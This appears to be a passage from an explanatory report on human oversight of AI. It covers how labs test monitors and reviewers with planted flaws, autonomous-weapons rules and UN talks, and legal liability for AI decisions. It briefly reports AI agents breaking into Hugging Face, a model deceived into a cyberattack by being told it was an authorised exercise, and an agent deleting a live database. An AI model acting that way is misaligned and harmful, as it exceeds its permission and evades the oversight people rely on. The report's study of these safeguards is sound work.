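The first is a miss rate, which testers measure by planting known flaws in agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American clinical laboratories already face a similar test, in which they must process samples without knowing the correct results.

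Testing the whole process matters because losses at each stage add up. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 160, its filtering software passes 120 of those to people, and the people recognise 90. The company could truthfully report that its monitors catch 80% of flaws, even though 55% get through the whole process.

Apollo has planted flaws to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively tested its summarising software or its human reviewers, and that OpenAI has yet to set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because human reviewers are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.

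Tests with planted flaws probably make review look more effective than it is, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one.

### Time from action to remedy

The second measure is how long it takes to stop and repair a fault. Pistillo and colleagues add up the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to remedy. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

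Nearly nine-tenths of the time passed after a person had started looking, so a faster monitor would have helped little. The reviewer may have needed to work out what the agent was doing, or may have lacked the authority to stop it. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in 2.5 hours. The first person to review a flag should be able to pause a run before fully understanding it, because an unnecessary pause usually wastes some computing time, while damage can spread if the run continues.

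This measure can mislead if a company applies it only to incidents that its monitors caught. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress describes an incident in April 2026 that went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An average of times measured from the monitor's flag would leave this incident out, so companies should measure from the agent's action, however late the incident is discovered.

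An early warning also does little good if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Companies can shorten the average review time by letting software close flags without a person. Pistillo and colleagues would make them report those cases separately. Otherwise, a company could appear to have sped up human review when it had only removed people from most cases.

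### Which decisions do AI companies reserve for people?

Senior people at AI companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but this may change as agents improve. Pistillo and colleagues think it is unclear which decisions the companies have committed to leave to humans however capable their agents become. In a November 2026 filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions", but it has not said which decisions.

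Pistillo and colleagues suggest what a list of non-delegable decisions might contain:

- starting a costly training run or greatly scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- pausing or continuing development after a risk assessment
- shutting down or retiring a model.

Weakening oversight is the most important of these, because an agent that could approve it could remove the checks on everything else. For the same reason, only people should be able to change the list.

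A list does not cover the many smaller choices that steer research. Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads across the whole company, but agents could lead every task in one line of research even if the average is 26%. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify such projects and to disclose how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone.

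A person can also sign off on a decision without having made it, as the specialists who followed Claude Code's random leanings showed. The third proposed measure is therefore the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override. For example, testers could give a release committee a recommendation that omits a failed safety test and see whether anyone asks for the missing result.

This test is hard to run because major decisions are rare. If a committee catches four of five flawed proposals, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 28% to 99%. The company must also ensure that no approved test proposal takes effect. It could get more data by having several groups of senior staff review altered versions of old decisions, although people are likely to be more careful in an exercise than when they are tired after a long week.

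Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to disclose every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people, and independent assessors to check the reports. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Independence will not help assessors much if the company can restrict what they see. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo said in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month safety pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model acting against its users.

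## Who authorises and reviews weapons that select their own targets?

Armed forces must also choose which decisions to reserve for people. The U.S. Department of Defense published its rules in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator is supervising and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because "any tank of this model" is not a specific group.

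### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers must let commanders and operators of both kinds of weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version kept the central phrase about human judgment, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

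Neither version defines "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have complained. The wording is flexible because a single fixed standard would be unworkable in some situations or too weak in others. A ship's crew facing 20 incoming missiles cannot approve each interception, but an operator tracking one vehicle through a town may have an hour to think. Without a definition, though, the officials who review a weapon largely decide what is appropriate for it.

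### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (putting them into operational use). One of these officials is the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
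| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its procedures and its training allow for it |
| Reliability | Plans exist for realistic testing | Testers have assessed the system under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials must also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. A weapon that has passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

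These officials are senior, but they all belong to the department that wants the weapon, so their review is not independent. It does require agreement among people with different jobs, any one of whom can refuse.

Several kinds of weapon need only the department's ordinary approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
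- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all.

Defensive weapons get lighter treatment because they must react quickly and the threat is usually obvious. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The restriction to equipment targets would not have protected them, because an aircraft counts as equipment even when it has a crew.

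In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials in the table. A waiver removes the two approvals and the list of things the officials must verify, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, as does the law of war. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require the department to announce them, so the public cannot tell how often the department waives the review. Civilian agencies, by contrast, must publish a summary when they waive the OMB's safeguards for AI.

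The 2023 text appears to remain in force as of early December 2026, although the organisation around it is changing quickly. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new manager position for uncrewed systems, reporting directly to the department's leadership, as Williams (2026) describes in *Under new management*. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo set deadlines for it two months after the proposal. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Even a small change to the definitions could matter more than a new command, because they determine which weapons go to the three officials.

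### Approving the weapon, the mission and the strike

People can exercise judgment over an autonomous weapon at three points. Suppose an army buys a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. Officials first approve the weapon, after asking how reliably it recognises a radar and in what conditions. Months or years later, a commander authorises a mission, such as searching one valley for 30 minutes and attacking only radars. When the drone finds a radar, an operator may approve the strike, or the drone may attack by itself.

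The officials who approve the weapon have time and test results, but they can't know who will be in the valley. The commander knows the valley, but that knowledge goes out of date while the drone is flying. The operator has the most recent information, but may have only seconds to use it and can lose contact with the drone if the enemy jams the signal.

The mission's limits determine how much can change after the commander's decision. As an illustration, suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a mission of *t* hours is

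1 − e^(−t/4).

That is about 12% for a 30-minute mission and 78% for a six-hour one. The weapon is equally accurate in both, but a commander who saw an empty valley has much less reason to rely on that observation after six hours. Enlarging the area has a similar effect. Limits on duration and area therefore restrict a weapon much as a spending limit restricts the refund agent.

Directive 3000.09 applies its strictest procedure when a weapon is approved. It requires weapons to be designed to stay within the commander's limits on time and area, but it allows strikes that nobody individually approves. Campaigners want firmer control of the mission. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the UN's expert group to keep draft wording under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and people could deactivate the weapon. That wording would still allow an approved drone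 to choose when to attack. People who think the decision to kill must never be delegated would also require a human to approve each strike.

### The case for a treaty on human control

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to cancel an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for comparing a destroyed radar with a risk to three lives. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that a person must make that comparison, close enough to the attack that the judgement reflects the facts.

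A treaty would also give armies a common standard. Austria made this argument at a meeting in September 2026, warning that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Without a treaty, a government that wants to keep people in control may fear that its rivals will gain an advantage by removing them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) stresses the danger to civilians if states fail to act while the technology advances.

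Compliance with the treaty would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may look identical and differ only in a single software setting. Inspectors could compare records of approvals with records of strikes, but a country at war is unlikely to share them. The treaty could still influence which weapons countries buy and how they train their soldiers, and it would give courts a clearer rule to apply afterwards.

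### The Red Cross's prohibitions and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) refers to human control but proposes more specific rules. Its 2021 *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others under limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Armies could use them only where civilians are absent, and people would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

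This approach lets commanders check most of the limits before launch. A limit such as "thirty minutes, this valley, radars only" is much easier to follow than "exercise meaningful control". The ban on targeting people also reflects what sensors can detect. A military radar gives off a recognisable signal. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but a machine may be unable to tell them from soldiers who are still fighting.

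Critics can reply that the ban might rule out a weapon that harms fewer civilians than the alternative. If an army would otherwise shell a trench beside a village, a drone that attacks only armed soldiers in the trench could be safer for the villagers. Tests would have to establish whether it is, and they would have to include soldiers who surrender.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to choose the form it takes. The United States was more willing to add detail to the rules, and asked for more meeting time to work out how existing law applies. It preferred voluntary norms at the conference in November, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate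 on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group that includes Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea has tried to turn existing law into more detailed rules, in draft articles listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The best argument for this position is that the law already governs the effects of weapons, whatever technology they use. Indiscriminate attacks are illegal whether a soldier or a program selects the targets, and a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians is already responsible. New technology may also reduce civilian deaths, as Russia and others argue, and a badly drafted definition could restrict defences that protect cities from missiles.

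The doctrine of command responsibility is less helpful when nobody acted recklessly. Commanders can be guilty under it if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, but a weapon is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. If a weapon kills civilians after a careful review and a reasonable order, existing law may hold no individual responsible, although the state may still owe compensation if it broke international law. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed draft wording that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, but that wording does not establish which person is responsible.

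### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). It called on the convention's members to complete the draft elements their expert group was preparing for an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states supported the resolution.

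The expert group finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. All 128 members agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons and governing their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft, described the weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

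The elements are not legally binding, and governments interpret them differently. Italy told the September meeting that people can exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Turkey says in another United Nations transcript that the wording on control creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. Both readings allow a commander to control a weapon by setting the mission's limits. However, France said that the final report left out, among other topics, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. This omission is serious because a commander's 30-minute limit means little if the weapon can extend it. Panama also regretted that the report lacks guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

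The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The expert group will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts will now draft an instrument but any government can still block a binding one.

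Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate without the states that object, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that many states would join them. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate processes could deepen the divisions. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

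### Can a rule secure human judgment before a weapon acts?

Even a clear rule has to work in the seconds before an attack. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, Burak Oktenli argues that American policy requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure it. The views are Oktenli's, not the academy's.

Oktenli identifies three problems. First, if a weapon acts by default while a person watches, it can finish its action before the person has time to intervene, leaving the commander responsible for the consequences of a decision that nobody made. Second, steps that look harmless can add up to serious harm, which a control that checks each step separately will miss. Third, an enemy can feed a system false information about what it has permission to do. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers falsely presented the operation to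 an AI model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations.

Oktenli would put the permission check outside the AI system, ideally in hardware that the system can't control. Before a high-stakes action, the weapon would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. The checks would depend on the target. A drone could move or collect more sensor data by itself, but would need a person's approval to attack near protected civilian buildings.

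This criticism understates the safeguards in Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon that can't keep within its time and area limits to stop or consult an operator. But the directive doesn't require a weapon to wait for a person while it stays within those limits. It also excludes cyber weapons altogether, so none of its requirements apply to the cyberattack example.

Aborting by default also has military drawbacks. An enemy who can jam the signal could stop every strike that needs approval, and a missile defence that waits for an answer may let the missile through. The default should therefore depend on which mistake would be worse. A drone that loses track of a radar can usually search for it again, but a ship under attack may be hit before approval arrives. Oktenli argues for the design but does not test it, so its effect on either kind of mission is still unknown.

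### Who trusts a machine's identification?

A mandatory pause helps only if the person uses it to think. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how people respond to advice about military targets. Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review under Directive 3000.09.

About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The advice could be wrong, so switching did not always improve the answer.

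People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched their answers.

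This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people's knowledge, so they can't show that training would change how much anyone relies on AI. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained officers might do better because they know the aircraft, or worse because they are tired and under fire. Armies therefore have reason to test their own operators by giving them wrong advice, as civilian employers can by planting errors.

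### What officers alleged about Lavender

The most detailed allegations of brief human review in war concern Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the software rated how likely people were to be in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

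According to the officers, the army approved general use of the lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were correct. Some said they then spent around 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account in a statement published by The Guardian in April 2024. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

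If the officers' figures are right, checking all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. The army did not attack everyone it listed, so this is not an estimate of deaths. Confirming only that a target is male can reveal that the software has picked out a woman by mistake, but not that it has picked out the wrong man.

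By the officers' account, the most important human decision came before any individual strike, when commanders accepted a list they knew was wrong about one person in ten. Anyone investigating responsibility would need to find out who made that decision, what they knew, and who approved each bombing.

The two accounts conflict about what Lavender does, but less about review than they seem to, because an army can require independent examination while its officers skip it under pressure. The officers who made the allegation were anonymous and few, and the military has an obvious interest in denying it. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, which sources they opened and how many names they rejected could help settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

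### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven, an AI system supplied by Palantir, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines intelligence and helps staff find and select targets. Newsweek reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

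A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That figure shows how much review the military needed, but not how much it did or how long each review took, since several teams can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Different people would be responsible in each case. If an old record listed the school as a military site, whoever had to keep it current may be at fault, and an approving officer could have studied the record at length without seeing the mistake. If someone warned that the building was a school, responsibility depends on who received the warning and why the strike went ahead. Over-reliance on AI is the only one of the three that is mainly a failure by the person reviewing the target.

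Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This could be true even if Maven contributed to the deaths, because software can work as designed and still display an old record. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision, but that does not show what information the human had.

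The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the approving officer saw a warning, or whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The reports also omit the number of proposed targets that people rejected, which would be some evidence of whether review changed anything.

According to published accounts, people approved the targets in both Gaza and Iran, so neither case involves an autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 defines one. The directive treats a weapon that only suggests targets to an operator as semi-autonomous, and it does not cover systems that are not weapons. Software like Maven can therefore probably enter service without the senior review, even though it may influence a thousand strikes in a day. A single new drone that finds and attacks radars by itself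 needs two rounds of approval. The number of people at risk would be a better guide to who should authorise a system than whether an operator gives the final approval.

The Pentagon could answer the main questions about Minab without revealing how Maven works. It could disclose when someone last checked what the building was, which offices received warnings, what the approving officer saw and how long the officer had to decide.

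## When must an institution answer for its machine's decision?

A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual officer is to blame. Similarly, a court can often hold a company or public body liable for what its software did without first finding an employee at fault. The claimant still needs a legal basis for holding the organisation liable, and there are five main ones.

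| Route | What ties the machine to an organisation | What someone must prove | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own act | The machine spoke or acted as part of the organisation's business | That the words or act broke a legal duty | Usually the deployer |
| Negligence | The organisation chose, set up or supervised the machine carelessly | Carelessness that caused the loss | Deployer, provider or both |
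| Agency | One organisation did part of another's work | That the second organisation handed over the work | Either organisation or both |
| Product liability | A company made the machine or its software | A defect that caused the damage, but not carelessness | Usually the manufacturer |
| Licence | A regulator's permission names a responsible organisation | A breach of the conditions, which the regulator usually has to show | The licence holder |

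These routes overlap. If the retailer's agent wrongly tells a customer that she can return a coat after 90 days, she can argue both that the statement was the retailer's own and that the retailer was careless to let the agent make it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page of the website said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later asked for the difference between the two fares, which the airline refused.

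Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed its customer Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently given misleading information, which Moffatt lost money by relying on. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) puts the damages at C$650.88.

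Moffatt won because the tribunal both treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show how much testing would have been enough. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it was not negligent, and a misled customer might then need to bring a claim on other grounds, such as consumer law.

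The case is better known than its legal authority warrants. Hedley (2024), in a message to fellow law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Its central point, that a company answers for what its chatbot tells customers, is still hard to dispute, since a company that could blame its chatbot would have a reason to let it mislead people. The Australian tax office avoided being held to its letter to Joseph Pintarich only because waiving interest required a decision under a statute. An airline could not use that defence, because it can be liable for misleading a customer without having made a statutory decision.

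### What a careful organisation should foresee

Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does if nobody could have predicted it. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that negligence law requires an organisation to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Agents have exceeded their instructions in well-publicised incidents, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Now that PocketOS has lost its database, a company that gives a coding agent permission to delete live data can hardly claim that a deletion was unforeseeable.

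The organisation then has to take reasonable precautions. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a backup that the agent cannot reach costs $2,000 a year, and without it there is a 1% chance of losing customer data worth $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000, so the company should buy the backup. Courts seldom have figures this precise, and the company usually knows far more about P than the person it harmed.

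California is testing in court what precautions an AI developer must take. In *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the suit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI both built and was testing those models, so it can't easily pass responsibility to a separate deployer. The allegations are unproven, and the case could settle without a ruling on which safeguards are adequate.

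### When the vendor is the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026).

American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an agent, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Mobley, the plaintiff, alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. Because the alleged agent is Workday, a company, the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent in law. Judge Lin decided only that the case could continue,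 and she has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

Agency normally requires the principal to have some control over the agent, but an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch the system apply them, so Workday could look more like an independent contractor. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if it never uses that right. An employer can switch off a feature, check the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This argument is persuasive for customers that can do all those things, but weaker for a small employer that has no practical way to check the results. It might also turn many ordinary suppliers into agents, though Chang would exclude a vendor that only provides a database and doesn't score anyone.

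In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to join a collective age discrimination claim. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists three rulings from summer 2026: Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential under attorney-client privilege, claims under California law could proceed, and Workday could not immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin also dismissed a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring.

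On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, many people may have joined over rejections in which the software played no part, but it would not rule out the software's involvement at the 112 employers. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

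Customers can still be liable for a decision when their software vendor is also held liable. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Without such a rule, an employer could say the vendor's software made the decision while the vendor says the employer did.

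### Software as a defective product

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older products.

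The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update it controlled, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

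The directive still does little for most people who dispute a machine's decision. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not for a refused loan, a missed refund or discrimination. If a system like Doctronic's renewed a dangerous prescription in Europe and injured a patient, the patient might have a claim under the directive, but Lena, who lost her loan because of someone else's debt, would not.

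The claim is also mainly against the manufacturer. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system as supplied would usually answer under other rules, but a hospital that substantially modifies it could legally become its manufacturer. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to help people sue for harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### A legal owner for every self-driving car

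Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains the fullest legal scheme for deciding in advance who answers for a machine. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test, which requires it to be able to travel safely and legally when nobody is controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. A car that needs a human on the loop therefore can't qualify. The official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), explain that authorisation changes who is legally responsible for the vehicle's behaviour.

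Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This could be the carmaker or the company that developed the driving software. It must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to carry out its duties. Its main duty is to ensure that the vehicle keeps passing the test, so it remains responsible after the sale. An authorisation takes effect only when the government enters it in a public register, which names the entity. If a car can travel with nobody ready to take over, the Act also provides for a licensed operator who must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

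Suppose an authorised car drives itself through a red light. The government asks whether a person driving the car would have committed an offence, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. If so, the car has committed a "traffic infraction", and the government does not have to show that the entity was careless. It can order the entity to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty, unless the only cause was the operator's failure to follow its licensing rules.

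Under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. People injured in the crash therefore do not have to wait for the regulator or prove whether a sensor, a software update or a missed repair caused it. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### What the person in the car is spared

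Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", someone who could take the controls but is not driving. While the self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. The car may signal them to take over, but they must be able to perceive the signal and have enough time to prepare. The car must drive safely in the meantime and deal safely with the situation if they do not respond.

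The protection ends when that time runs out, except for offences caused by the car failing to handle the missed handover as required. The user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive, pay tolls and avoid leaving the car parked illegally. They also commit an offence if they use a car that is obviously in a dangerous state, and they lose the protection if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. These duties cover things a passenger can realistically control. The user-in-charge doesn't have to spot a cyclist in half a second after an hour of reading, so they are much less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

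### Withdrawing permission

The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation with the entity's agreement. It can also do so without agreement if the entity has breached a requirement, the car has committed an infraction or the car no longer passes the test in every place it is authorised to drive. It can suspend an authorisation on suspicion while officials investigate. Under the ordinary procedure, it must first notify the entity and consider its reply.

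A suspension can take effect as soon as officials notify the entity, which creates a risk for someone already in the car. The Act therefore preserves the user's protection if they could not reasonably have known about the suspension. Few authority grants for AI agents contain a similar protection. The retailer should decide in advance what happens if it withdraws its agent's authority at noon and a customer accepts the agent's offer five minutes later.

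### The scheme is not yet working

As of 12 June 2026, the authorisation scheme and the protection for users were not yet in force. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In a ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood said the government plans to put the principles to Parliament in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS says it expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of that year.

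One part of the 2024 Act did start on 15 May 2026. It allows permits for self-driving passenger services, with or without a person on board. Popa reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that by early September no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software drives, although the Act was written to protect that person.

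### Should deployers pay without proof of fault?

Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. One argument for applying it to deployers is that victims rarely have the evidence to prove carelessness. Mobley's lawyers, for example, can't see Workday's bias tests.

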